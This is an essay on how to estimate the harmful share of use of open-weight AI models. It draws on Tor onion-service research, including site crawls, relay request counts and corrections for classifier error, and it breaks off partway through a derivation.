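# Measuring the balance of beneficial and harmful uses of openly released AI models

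## Tor, open-weight models and what an outside observer can see

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. People use such models for research, programming and translation, and also for fraud, hacking and the production of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). To judge whether publishing a model was wise, it would help to know what fraction of its use is harmful.

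Even the developer of an open-weight model does not know the balance of beneficial and harmful uses. A company that keeps its model closed runs it on its own servers, where it can count requests, classify them and shut accounts. Once it publishes the weights, it can do this only for use that still passes through its servers. Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, drew up the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework acknowledges that after release a developer can no longer watch how people deploy the model, spot abuse as it builds up, or trace a particular misuse to its source. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that this makes it harder to weigh the downsides of release against the benefits.

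Open models clearly have both beneficial and harmful uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require access to the weights. It identified eight kinds of research use, five of which were possible only with that access. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. Neither finding includes the total amount of use, which is needed to calculate what share is beneficial or harmful. Measuring that balance is becoming more pressing because the strongest open models now trail the strongest closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to a British government analysis reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

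Researchers have studied a similar question for over a decade about Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides who is talking to whom on the internet. Dissidents and drug dealers both use it, and the people who build it can't see them doing so. Published figures for its harmful share range from 6.7 per cent of users to more than 80 per cent of requests for onion sites. Much of this range comes from differences in what the researchers counted, and what they could count depended on which part of the network they observed.

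### How Tor carries traffic

Tor sends a user's traffic through three intermediary servers, called relays, because the operator of a single relay could easily match the traffic going in with the traffic coming out. *The Tor Dark Net* (Owen and Savage, 2015) explains that an outside observer could not easily do the same, since they would see only encrypted traffic from many people entering and leaving the relay. The user's software, called the client, picks an entry relay (or guard), a middle relay and an exit relay, and wraps each message in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer, revealing only the address of the next stop. The exit relay passes the message to the ordinary website, which sees the exit relay's address instead of the user's. Tor does not encrypt this last stretch, so the exit operator can read anything the user sends to a site without HTTPS, the standard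 encryption for web pages, as *Chapter 2* of the online handbook Navigating the Darkweb explains.

Tor also lets people run websites and other services inside the network. Such an onion service hides its own location as well as the visitor's, and a client cannot simply connect to its internet address. The two sides have to find each other through relays. The Tor Project's *Protocol overview*, from the non-profit organisation that develops the software, sets out how:

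1. The service picks several relays as introduction points and keeps a circuit, a path through several relays, open to each.
2. It writes a descriptor, a signed record listing those introduction points, and uploads it to a set of directory relays. The set changes periodically.
3. A client that has the onion address, perhaps from a friend or a public web page, works out which directory relays hold the record and sends one of them a descriptor request.
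4. The client picks a further relay as the rendezvous relay and leaves a one-time secret there.
5. Through an introduction point, the client tells the service which rendezvous relay it chose, and passes on the secret.
6. The service builds its own circuit to the rendezvous relay and presents the secret, and the relay joins the two circuits.

According to a Tor Project guide, the finished connection runs through six relays, three chosen by each side. It has no exit relay because the traffic never leaves the Tor network.

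| Relay position | What its operator learns | What its operator does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The user's internet address; when and how much the user sends | Which website or onion service is at the other end |
| Middle | The two neighbouring relays | The user and the destination |
| Exit | Which ordinary website receives the traffic; its contents if the site lacks HTTPS | The user's address |
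| Directory | That somebody has requested a certain descriptor | Who requested it; under the current protocol, which site it belongs to, unless the operator already has the onion address |
| Introduction point | That somebody wants to reach a service using this relay | Who that is, where the service runs, and which rendezvous relay the client chose |
| Rendezvous | That two circuits are exchanging encrypted data | Both parties and everything they send |

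Operators of Tor entry relays can roughly estimate the number of users by counting internet addresses, but they can't see what those people use Tor for. Exit relay operators can classify the destinations people visit, but they can't tell whether a hundred visits came from a hundred people or from one.

A directory relay is the most informative place to observe onion sites, though it once revealed more. When Owen and Savage collected their data, six directory relays held each descriptor, and anyone who ran one could compile a list of onion addresses and visit the sites. Under the current protocol, a service signs each period's descriptor with a temporary key derived from its permanent one, and encrypts the body. A directory operator who already has the onion address can derive the same temporary key and recognise the descriptor, but other operators see only requests for a record they cannot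 read. Sites that keep their addresses private are therefore missing from the sampling frame, the list or stream from which a researcher draws a sample. Descriptor requests also do not measure visits, because a client that already holds an up-to-date descriptor does not request another.

### Where a published model goes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. The distinction hardly matters to an outside observer, because the weights are enough to run the model and anyone can copy them. If a repository takes a model down, casual users will stop finding it, but copies already on other machines will keep working and can't be recalled.

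People usually first look for an open-weight model on a repository such as Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The repository's operator can record which account or internet address downloaded which files, and when. Some developers also collect more information at this stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a gated download for Apertus 1.5 that records each downloader's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. This produces a list of people who downloaded the model, but it doesn't show what they did next, and anyone on the list can pass the files to someone who isn't. Casper and colleagues note that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gets over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. Some of those copies may never be used, while a single copy may serve a whole company.

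If the copy ends up on a personal computer, the prompts and answers need never leave it. Ollama is a popular program for running models this way. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that the company behind it has no access to what people type or receive when they run models locally. The company may collect the user's internet address, the program's version, which models the user downloads, and a count of requests. So even the best-placed outside observer of local use can at most count requests, without knowing which are beneficial or harmful, and only for people who use Ollama while connected to the internet.

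An organisation may instead run the model on its own server for its staff or customers. Its administrators can then log all use of the model, but the developer and the repository's operators see none of it. Outsiders can learn about this use only if the administrators share their records or leave the server open to the internet.

The third destination is a hosting company, which runs the model on its machines and sells access. Much as with a closed model, prompts, answers, accounts and payments all pass through the host, which can log them but may choose not to. Ollama, which also sells hosted access, says it processes those prompts only for as long as it takes to answer them. When the paying customer is another company's app, the host sees the app's requests but may know nothing about the person typing. The original developer sees hosted use only where it is also the host.

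At any of these stages, somebody can retrain the model, perhaps so that it no longer refuses requests, and publish the modified version, which then spreads by the same routes. Casper and colleagues survey techniques for tracing modified models, including marks hidden in the weights and statistical tests of whether two models share an ancestor. Common alterations such as further training or compression can erase the marks. Even a perfect tracing method would identify only which model somebody was running, so the share of its answers that did harm would remain unknown.

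### The unit behind a percentage

The harmful share is the number of harmful units divided by the total number of units, so it has no meaning until the unit is specified. Suppose a small network has ten sites, three of which sell stolen card details, and a hundred people use it on a given day. Ninety-six visit only the harmless sites, spending half an hour and sending five requests each. The other four visit only the card shops, for three hours each, using a program that checks for new stock and sends 180 requests per person. The harmful share is then 30% by sites, 4% by users, 20% by time spent and 60% by requests.

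| Unit | Harmful | All | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Requests | 720 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Users | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Hours | 12 | 60 | 20% |

All four percentages are correct and describe the same day, so a newspaper could accurately report that most traffic on the network is criminal, and the network's operators could accurately reply that 96 per cent of their users are law-abiding. The percentages for requests and users differ only because of the stock-checking program. The example leaves out people who visit both kinds of site, and somebody would have to choose a rule for whether to count them as harmful users.

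Harmful use of open models can be measured as a share of published models, downloads, requests, sessions, users or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A fraudster who has a model write ten thousand letters overnight counts as one user and perhaps one session but accounts for a great many tokens. The best unit depends on the question. Someone asking whether a release mostly attracts offenders would count users, while a host planning how many flagged conversations its staff must review would count requests or sessions. Whatever the unit, much of the remaining use will be idle or trivial rather than beneficial.

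### Harmful, illegal and against the terms

The numerator must be defined just as carefully, because harmful uses, illegal uses and uses that break a provider's terms are different categories. A use is harmful if it injures somebody or helps cause an injury, illegal if a law that applies to the user forbids it, and a breach of terms if the provider's contract or policy forbids it. The categories overlap heavily for something like CSAM, but less so elsewhere. A dissident who reads a banned newspaper through Tor breaks the law but harms nobody, while someone who has a model write a cruel but lawful message to a former partner causes harm legally. A hosting company may prohibit erotic fiction that is legal and hurts no one.

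Owen and Savage sorted onion sites by subject rather than by legality, because a whistle-blowing site, for example, may be lawful in one country and criminal in another, or become criminal once it carries classified documents. They still suggested that most of the sites would probably count as illegal or immoral in many Western countries. Subject categories are the better choice because they let readers apply a different legal or moral standard afterwards.

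Open-weight models often have no terms of use, although such terms look like a more definite standard. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2 per cent referred to an acceptable-use policy, and 61.4 per cent carried permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which leave little or no room for restrictions on use. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but their licences and documentation do not mention it. A count of broken terms would therefore include or omit the same phishing email depending on which model wrote it. Hosts also have their own terms, so a host's count of violations measures conduct against that host's rules.

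Even with a complete log of activity, an observer would still have trouble telling beneficial uses from harmful ones. A request for code that exploits a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to fix the flaw, and the text can be identical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that once weights are public, legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart.

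### How far the comparison with Tor goes

Nobody has such a log for either Tor or open-weight models. *Infrastructural power*, which draws on Collier's interviews with twenty-six developers, relay operators and other members of the Tor community, describes a network whose designers deliberately removed the points from which anyone could watch or control its users. They did this both on principle and to keep the people who run the network from becoming targets. The Tor Project therefore has no useful user data to analyse or give to the police. Developers of open-weight models are in a similar position, though for most of them it is a by-product of publishing the weights.

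The organizations that release Tor and open-weight models also have an interest in how much harmful use is found. The Tor Project condemns criminal use of its software and argues in *Doesn't Tor enable criminals to do bad things?* that the intent lies with the criminals, who would have other tools if Tor vanished. That may well be right, but the argument is about responsibility and substitutes and doesn't measure how much harmful use there is. A company that gives models away has a similar reason to hope for a low estimate of harmful use, while a competitor that sells closed models has a reason to hope for a high one.

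Outside researchers can sample Tor traffic but not the local use of open-weight models. Tor traffic crosses shared relays, which anyone may volunteer to run, and the client rather than the relay operator chooses which relays to use. A researcher with a few relays therefore receives a sample of the whole network's traffic and can scale it up. In *Understanding Tor Usage with Privacy-Preserving Measurement*, Mani, Wilson-Brown and colleagues (2018) counted 32 million streams (single connections to a destination) at relays with 1.5 per cent of the network's exit capacity. Dividing by that share gave about 2.1 billion streams for all of Tor, give or take 0.4 billion. Prompts to a locally run model don't pass through anyone else's machines, so researchers have no equivalent sample to collect.

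Many onion sites also stay up long enough for researchers to visit and read them. The nearest equivalent for models is a modified model in a public repository, but that is a tool, and its page does not show what people did with it.

Studies of models must therefore rely on visible uses, and visibility is probably related to harm. Someone planning a crime has a reason to avoid a company that keeps logs. Let *w* be the fraction of all requests that hosts can see, *h* the harmful share among those, and *l* the harmful share among the rest. The overall share is then *wh* + (1 − *w*)*l*. Suppose that hosts see half of all requests and find 1 per cent of those harmful. Since *l* could in principle be anything from zero to 100 per cent, the overall share could be anything from 0.5 to 50.5 per cent. A larger sample of hosted requests would give a more precise estimate of *h* but barely narrow that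 range. In practice, nobody knows *w* either.

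## Crawls of onion sites: what share of addresses is illicit

Most onion sites show their front page to anybody who has the address. Researchers can therefore study what the sites are for by collecting addresses, visiting them with a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, and counting the ones that offer something illicit. Published shares range from 44 to 74 per cent for illicit content in general, and from about 9 to 27 per cent for CSAM alone. Much of that spread comes from choices the researchers made in doing this.

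### How a crawl produces a percentage

A crawl starts from a list of known addresses, called seeds, which researchers take from search engines and link directories. The crawler visits each seed, collects the onion links on the page and follows those in turn. It misses any site that nobody links to, and onion sites seldom link to one another. Owen and Savage found that 59 per cent of the sites they visited linked only to their own pages and 18 per cent linked to any other onion site.

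Biryukov, Pustogarov and colleagues (2013), in *Content and popularity analysis of Tor hidden services*, collected onion addresses from Tor's directory relays rather than from links or search engines. Tor listed at most two relays per internet address, but it also recorded how long the unlisted ones had been running. The researchers rented 58 internet addresses and ran many relays on each for 25 hours, long enough for even the unlisted ones to qualify as directories. They then made the listed relays unreachable a few at a time, so that unlisted ones replaced them and received new descriptors. On 4 February 2013 this gave them 39,824 onion addresses. Three popular link directories of the time listed 624, and the search engine Ahmia had 1,033. The Tor Project has since fixed the flaw, and the current protocol hides addresses from directory relays, so recent studies depend on links and search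 engines again.

Next the crawler fetches the pages. Many addresses never respond, and others respond only now and then, so *Snorkeling in dark waters* (Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana Portillo and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) tried each one up to five times. Of its 6,816 seed addresses, 83 per cent were unreachable. Crawlers of this kind usually save only text, because downloading an image of child abuse is itself a crime. Researchers therefore have to judge a site by its wording.

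The third step removes copies, since one site may be available at hundreds of addresses. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues first looked for pages with identical code. They then compared the remaining pages using a similarity score, weighted 70 per cent on text and 30 per cent on page structure, and treated two pages as copies if they scored above 90 per cent. When they checked a sample by hand, 97 per cent of the matches were correct.

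The last step is to label the remaining sites. Most teams label some by hand and train a classifier on them, or use ready-made software, as Biryukov and colleagues did. Owen and Savage read every site themselves. They criticise the use of ready-made software because it put popular child abuse sites under "Adult", together with legal pornography.

### What the main crawls found

According to *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* (Nurmi, Paju and colleagues, 2024), Guitton made the first systematic count in 2013. Guitton found CSAM on 206 of 1,171 onion services, or 17.6 per cent, and therefore argued against developing onion services further. A year later, Spitters and colleagues estimated that 17 per cent of onion websites carried sexual material of any kind and that about half of this was CSAM, which gives a CSAM share roughly half of Guitton's.

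Biryukov and colleagues began with far more addresses but could label only a few of them. They collected 39,824 addresses, but when they scanned them ten or more days later, only 24,511 still had a descriptor. More than half of the addresses belonged to computers infected with Skynet, a program that lets criminals control other people's machines remotely, and these had no web pages to read. The team got a response from 6,579 web destinations, of which 3,050 remained after they dropped near-empty pages, error messages and duplicates. They then excluded sites in languages other than English and another 805 that showed only a hosting service's default page. Of the remaining 1,813 sites, 44 per cent dealt in drugs, adult content, counterfeits or weapons.

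That comes to about 800 sites, or 2 per cent of the addresses collected. But if each infected computer counts as a harmful address, the harmful share of the same collection is above 50 per cent. The 44 per cent figure is also only a rough measure of the illicit share, because it includes legal pornography and leaves out a category called "Services", which covered money laundering and contract killing.

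Moore and Rid's *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet* (2016) is the source of the often-repeated claim that most onion sites are criminal. They found 5,205 live sites, of which 2,482 showed nothing they could classify. They judged 1,547 sites illicit, which is 57 per cent of the 2,723 they could classify and 30 per cent of all live sites. It is hard to say which denominator is better, because a site with an empty front page may be abandoned or may keep its content at a private path known only to its users.

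Two later crawls of similar material produced different results. Avarikioti, Brunner and colleagues (2018), in *Structure and Content of the Visible Darknet*, followed links to more than 34,000 services, found 10,000 of them online, and classified about half of the visible content as apparently licit. Much of the licit content consisted of software repositories, blogs and activist sites. Zabihimayvan, Doran and colleagues (2019), in *A Broad Evaluation of the Tor English Content Ecosystem*, started from 20,000 seed addresses and found that markets for illegal drugs and services were the dominant type of site. Nurmi and colleagues point out that the second study never mentions CSAM, despite its claim to be broad, and they suspect that its authors left it out.

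Nurmi and colleagues looked only for CSAM. Their crawlers gathered text from 176,683 onion addresses between 2018 and 2023. For each year they drew 10,000 addresses at random and removed duplicates by comparing titles and sentences. They searched the remaining text for 404 phrases that explicitly refer to sexual activity with children. Separately, they ran a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs how often each word occurs in known CSAM pages and in other pages. They also read the text of 1,000 sites a year themselves. For 2023 the three methods gave CSAM shares between 16.2 and 23.8 per cent.

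Their readings by hand show how much the answer moves from year to year:

| Year | Share with CSAM, of 1,000 read |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.0% |
| 2019 | 10.8% |
| 2020 | 19.0% |
| 2021 | 27.2% |
| 2022 | 19.5% |
| 2023 | 22.1% |

A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of less than three percentage points, so random variation can't explain the rise to 2021 or the fall after it. Either onion sites changed that much, or the crawlers reached different parts of Tor in different years. The second explanation is quite plausible, since Nurmi and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours sites with many incoming links and many addresses.

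Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues report the highest recent figure. In eight months their crawler reached 24,911 sites, of which 4,008 were unique onion sites, and they classed 74.4 per cent of the unique sites as dedicated to cybercrime. They were looking for such sites, and found seeds for the crawl by taking characteristic words from the thread titles of underground forums, such as "drugs", "hacking" and "carding" (trade in stolen card details), and entering them into three Tor search engines. They also trained their classifier on only eleven kinds of site, having dropped politics and art for lack of examples and personal pages because they overlapped with other categories, so a dissident's blog would have had to go under some other label. The 74.4 per cent therefore describes fairly what somebody finds by searching for crime, but is a poor estimate for onion sites as a whole.

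The same study reports 159 sites with child abuse content. Even if all were unique, they would make up only 4 per cent of the unique sites, compared with the fifth that Nurmi and colleagues found. The seeds probably explain much of the gap, because the keywords came from forums about other kinds of crime and Ahmia, one of the three search engines, filters CSAM out of its results.

The newest count of onion addresses distributing CSAM comes without a total number of addresses. Tampere University's *Tor network research raised an early alarm* (2025) reports that a European project detected 50,000 such addresses in 2025 and passed them to the police. *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots* (Paju, Abdullah and Nurmi, 2026) puts the number of onion addresses at roughly 800,000. The ratio of the two figures, 6 per cent, is not a reliable estimate of the share,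 because the 50,000 built up over months and the 800,000 includes chat servers, file stores and everything else that isn't a website.

| Study | Sites labelled | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitton | 1,171 | CSAM | 17.6% |
| Biryukov and colleagues | 1,813, in English | Drugs, adult content, counterfeits, weapons | 44% |
| Moore and Rid | 2,723 with readable content | Any illicit material | 57% |
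| Avarikioti and colleagues | About 10,000 online | Anything not apparently licit | About half |
| Nurmi and colleagues | 10,000 addresses for 2023, less duplicates | CSAM | 16.2–23.8% |
| Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues | About 4,000 unique sites | Cybercrime | 74.4% |

### Why the figures differ

How a study treats copied sites can change its result more than any other single choice. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the sites they reached were copies of others. Two sites had 1,126 and 1,203 copies, which together made up more than 9 per cent of all the addresses. If both sold forged banknotes, they would account for more than nine percentage points of the illicit share in a crawl that counted addresses.

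Nurmi and colleagues measured how much duplicate sites change the result. In December 2022 they searched 10,000 addresses for eleven explicit phrases, and 2,642 of them (26.4 per cent) matched. After they removed duplicates, 306 of the remaining 2,142 distinct sites (14.3 per cent) matched. The matching sites had almost nine addresses each on average, and the others about four. Police who want to know how many addresses they must block need the first figure, but the second is the right one for estimating how many such sites exist.

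Some copies are frauds. Among the copies that were not identical, Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues found 1,409 with a changed Bitcoin address. An impostor may have cloned a shop to collect its customers' payments, or the owner may have changed the address between two visits. Biryukov and colleagues found 15 addresses beginning with "silkroa", after the drug market Silk Road, and at least one was a fake login page for stealing passwords. A fake shop that takes payment for cocaine and sends nothing defrauds the buyer but supplies no drugs. A crawler that reads the text will count it among the real dealers, and nobody has measured how many dealers on Tor are real.

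Short-lived sites are a less certain source of error. Owen and Savage found that only 15 per cent of onion services lasted for long, so a crawl that runs for months counts sites that were never online at the same time. They limited their crawl to one month for this reason. Counting such sites together would bias the illicit share only if illicit sites tended to last for a longer or shorter time than others. *Onion under Microscope* (2021) compared its crawls with a public set of 10,250 labelled services and found much the same mix of content in the services that persisted as in the whole set, which suggests that lifespan is largely unrelated to content. But that comparison leaves out services that were empty, locked or down, and these may well include the shortest-lived ones.

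Crawls also miss whatever isn't a public website. On 1 January 2023 the Tor Project counted 693,683 onion addresses, about four times as many as Nurmi and colleagues had gathered in five years. Many of these may have been chat or file-sharing services, or sites whose owners gave the address to only a few friends. Such private services could be more benign than the public ones or much worse, and a crawl can't show which. Tampere University nonetheless summarised the finding as 20 per cent of "all onion sites" hosting CSAM.

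Definitions account for the rest. The phrase search used by Nurmi and colleagues counts link directories that describe CSAM sites but host no images, though these don't meet their own definition of sharing CSAM. The search also misses sites that advertise such material in euphemisms instead of explicit phrases.

### A drug market that a crawler may have missed

A dispute over Silk Road 2 suggests that even a single marketplace is hard to crawl, although all its pages are in one place. Silk Road 2 opened after the FBI closed the original Silk Road in October 2013. Dolliver (2015), in *Evaluating drug trafficking on the Tor Network*, crawled it in August and September 2014 and found 1,834 items for sale, of which 348, or 19 per cent, were drugs. Dolliver concluded that Silk Road 2 was much smaller than the original and was not primarily a drug market. The site's own counters showed far more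 listings, which Dolliver attributed to exaggeration by its administrators.

Aldridge and Décary-Hétu, in *A response to Dolliver's "Evaluating drug trafficking on the Tor Network"*, thought a faulty crawler was the more likely explanation. They had found 6,411 drug listings on the same market in July 2014, more than eighteen times Dolliver's number, and the independent researcher Gwern Branwen had recorded over 3,200 each week in September. They thought a result so different from everything previously known about these markets should have prompted a second crawl or a manual check.

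Demant, Munksgaard and Branwen (2016), in *A replication and methodological critique*, then repeated the study. They did not have Dolliver's data, so they applied the same method to a second dataset and found at least 12,259 items. They concluded that only methodology could explain such large differences, and asked researchers to publish their datasets, the number of pages downloaded and the error logs. The critics have the better case, because two separate collections contradicted Dolliver's figures, and the claim that the market had inflated its counters doesn't account for listings that other crawlers had downloaded.

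Dutch police seized the database of another market, Hansa, which allowed an unusually direct test of such crawls. Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement by Proxy*, compared crawls of Hansa's public pages with that database. Even a decent crawling routine missed about 46 per cent of the market's listings, reviews and users. In simulated markets, a single crawl, which is what Dolliver had used, captured 14 per cent on average, and two crawls captured 30 per cent. The listings that the Hansa crawls missed also differed from the rest in price, number of views and type of product. This difference matters more for estimating a harmful share than the missing volume does, because losing listings at random would not bias the percentages.

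### Correcting for classifier error

Even with a complete set of pages, a classifier will mislabel some. Nurmi and colleagues corrected for this in their December 2022 test by checking for errors among both the matching and the non-matching sites. Of the 306 sites that matched, 20 were false positives, leaving 286. They estimated that 6.0 per cent of the 1,836 sites that did not match, or about 110, also had CSAM. Adding these gives a corrected count of 396 sites, which raises the share from 14.3 to 18.5 per cent.

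Checking each new sample by hand is laborious. If the classifier's error rates are already known, a formula can do the same job. Two rates are needed: the sensitivity *Se*, which is the fraction of harmful sites that the classifier catches, and the specificity *Sp*, the fraction of harmless sites that it correctly passes. Let *p* be the true harmful share and *m* the share that the classifier flags. The flagged sites are the harmful ones it catches plus the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

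*m* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*m* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Nurmi and colleagues report that their phrase matcher correctly classified 85.4 per cent of CSAM sites and 98.6 per cent of other sites. If it flags 20 per cent of a sample, the true share is (0.20 + 0.986 − 1) / (0.854 + 0.986 − 1) = 0.186 / 0.84, or about 22 per cent. The true share is slightly higher because the matcher misses more sites than it wrongly flags.

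If the same matcher flags only 2 per cent, the formula gives 0.006 / 0.84, or about 0.7 per cent, so the raw figure is nearly three times the corrected one. In a sample of 10,000 sites, the matcher would flag 200, about 61 of them harmful and 139 harmless. When almost everything in a sample is harmless, even a small error rate on harmless items can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. The estimate reaches zero at a flagged share of 1.4 per cent, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags.

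Rare harms are also hard to measure because the corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity, which nobody knows exactly. If the true specificity were 98.0 per cent, a flagged share of 2 per cent would mean no harmful sites, and if it were 99.2 per cent, it would mean 1.4 per cent. Over the same range, the larger estimate only changes from 21.6 to 22.7 per cent. A researcher would have to check about 1,500 harmless sites by hand to estimate the specificity to within 0.6 percentage points. Those sites must also resemble the new sample, because a matcher tested mostly on blogs and software pages will raise more false alarms in a sample full of legal pornography than the test suggested.

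### Sites and visitors

Even a complete, perfectly labelled list of onion sites would give only the illicit share of sites, not of visits. Owen and Savage found that child abuse sites made up 2 per cent of onion sites but received more than 80 per cent of the requests. A count of sites can also overstate illicit use, since a thousand clones of a fake card shop may have no customers. Paju and colleagues point out more generally that studies of content may not reflect what users want. To learn which sites people visit, researchers have to observe the network's relays.

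## Relay operators' counts of onion-service requests and users

Researchers who ran Tor relays and recorded how people used them have estimated harmful use at 6.7 per cent of all Tor users and at more than 80 per cent of requests for onion sites. These figures measure different things, so in principle both could be right. Gareth Owen of the University of Portsmouth, who later published as Gareth Owenson, worked on both studies.

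### Forty relays in the directory

Owen presented the first study in December 2014 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Germany, and published it with Savage in 2015. A student with a hosting company had given them enough server capacity for 40 relays, which they ran for about 160 days between March and September 2014. All 40 joined the directory, which then had about 3,000 relays. The researchers logged the descriptors that onion services uploaded to their relays and counted how often clients requested each one.

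Each service left copies of its descriptor on six directory relays a day, so the researchers could see a useful sample of services from even this small part of the directory. The chance that one copy went to somebody else's relay was 2,960 in 3,000, and the chance that all six did was (2,960/3,000)⁶, or 92.3 per cent. The researchers therefore had about an 8 per cent chance of seeing a particular service on any given day, which comes to roughly 3,500 of the 45,000 services they estimate were online on an average day.

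The six positions changed daily and more or less at random. The team would therefore see a service that stayed up for all 160 days on about 12 of those days, and the chance of missing it altogether was about three in a million. A service that lasted a single day had only an 8 per cent chance of being seen, so the 80,000 addresses the team collected must omit most of the very short-lived services.

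Towards the end of the period, they crawled the sites, saving only text, and sorted them by hand into 22 categories. When they could not tell whether a site showed child abuse or legal pornography, they labelled it pornography, which lowered the abuse count. Drugs were the largest category. Child abuse sites made up about 2 per cent of the sites but received more than 80 per cent of the descriptor requests.

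The published selection of well-known addresses suggests how few sites may lie behind that figure:

| Onion service | Requests a day | Days observed |
|---|---|---|
| A child abuse site | 168,152 | 12 |
| Silk Road 2, a drug market | 8,067 | 11 |
| Agora, a drug market | 3,035 | 8 |
| DuckDuckGo, a search engine | 1,223 | 4 |
| The Hidden Wiki, a link directory | 555 | 12 |

One abuse site received about twenty times as many requests as the most famous drug market on Tor. If a site of that size closed or lost half its visitors, abuse sites' overall share of requests could change considerably. The researchers saw the site on only 12 days, about as many as expected for a site that was always online, but that is a small sample for an address that accounts for so much of the result.

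### Requests that the 80 per cent leaves out

The denominator includes only requests for existing descriptors of onion services that offered a website the crawler could then reach and the researchers could label. It is therefore much narrower than all onion traffic, and excludes chat servers, file stores and other services that were not websites.

The largest omission was requests for services that no longer existed. Almost all of the 40 most requested dead addresses had belonged to command servers for botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. After a command server disappears, the infected computers keep sending requests for its address. Four dead addresses belonging to one botnet, Sefnit, together received about 1.97 million requests a day, nearly twelve times as many as the busiest child abuse site. Later measurements showed that most descriptor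 requests on Tor fail.

Leaving out the Sefnit botnet's requests is sensible if the question is what people choose to visit, since the owners of infected computers did not choose to make them. But including them would reduce the abuse share from 80 per cent to a small fraction of that, and would probably raise the share that came from some kind of crime above 80 per cent, because botnets are criminal too.

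Journalists did not always report the figure as defined. SC Media correctly reported that Owen's team had first removed botnet traffic, and put abuse at 83 per cent of the remainder, but elsewhere in the same article it called the finding a share of all Tor traffic. ITPro's *Majority of hidden Tor site requests lead to child abuse images* gave the share as 75 per cent. Some years later, Homeland Security Today wrote in its introduction to an interview with Owenson that 80 per cent of sites on Tor's dark web were devoted to child pornography, overstating the share about fortyfold.

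Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's original designers, answered the first press reports in a statement that Nick Mathewson posted as *Tor: 80 percent of ??? percent of 1-2 percent abusive*. Dingledine pointed out that onion services accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of Tor's traffic. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought 80 per cent of everything on Tor was child abuse material, but it doesn't affect the share within onion sites. The two percentages also can't be multiplied together, because the 80 per cent is a share of descriptor requests and the 1.5 per cent is a share of data.

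Dingledine's second, more fundamental objection is that the researchers collected requests for six months but labelled only the sites still online when they crawled them, by which time most of the services had gone. The results could mean that people mostly visited abuse sites, or that abuse sites stayed online longer than the others and so were still there to be labelled.

If *c* is the fraction of all successful website requests that went to sites the researchers labelled, and *a* is the abuse share among the rest, the true abuse share is 0.8*c* + *a*(1 − *c*), where 0.8 is the abuse share among requests to labelled sites. Whatever the unlabelled sites contained, the true share is between 72 and 82 per cent if *c* was 90 per cent, and between 40 and 90 per cent if *c* was 50 per cent.

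Neither side published *c*, but a later study gives some reason to think it was fairly high. In *The darknet's smaller than we thought*, Owenson, Cortes and Lewman repeated the exercise with six relays, this time testing each new service as soon as it uploaded a descriptor and then every two hours. About 30 per cent of the services never answered, and fewer than half were still reachable after 24 hours. Such services have little time to attract visitors. However, a popular site that ran all spring and closed in August would also be missing from the 2014 figures, and a few sites like that could have mattered more than thousands that lasted a day.

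### How many people make a request

Request counts are a poor measure of use, even for the sites that the researchers labeled. Mathewson, also one of Tor's designers, described the problems in a second post, *Some thoughts on Hidden Services*. A client reuses a descriptor that it already holds, so someone who spends a whole evening at one site makes about one request, while someone who looks at a hundred sites for one second each makes about a hundred.

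Unreliable sites also distort the counts. Because of bugs in older versions of Tor, clients sent many more requests for a service that was often down than for a stable one. The researchers removed requests for services with no descriptor, but a site can have a valid descriptor and still fail to answer. Repeated requests for such a site would have stayed in the count.

Mathewson illustrated this with an imaginary network on which 10 people read conspiracy theories, 100 buy Cuban cigars and 1,000 chat. The post describes their habits but does not work out the totals, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose each conspiracy theorist visits 40 sites a day and needs two requests per site because the sites are unreliable, making 80 requests a day. Each cigar buyer makes two purchases a month and looks at one or two sites each time, making about three requests a month. Each chat user logs in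 to one network once a day.

| Group | People | Requests per person per day | Requests per day | Share of people | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorists | 10 | 80 | 800 | 0.9% | 44.2% |
| Cigar buyers | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| Chat users | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 90.1% | 55.2% |

Fewer than 1 per cent of users make 44 per cent of the requests. Conspiracy theories receive eighty times as many requests as cigars, but ten times as many people buy cigars, so a researcher who looked only at requests would misjudge which is more popular.

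The same reasoning can be turned round to ask how many people might have been behind the 80 per cent. Let *u* be the fraction of onion-site users who visit abuse sites, and suppose that each of them makes *k* times as many requests as other users. The abuse share of requests is *uk* / (*uk* + 1 − *u*). Setting this to 0.8 and solving for *u* gives *u* = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2*k*):

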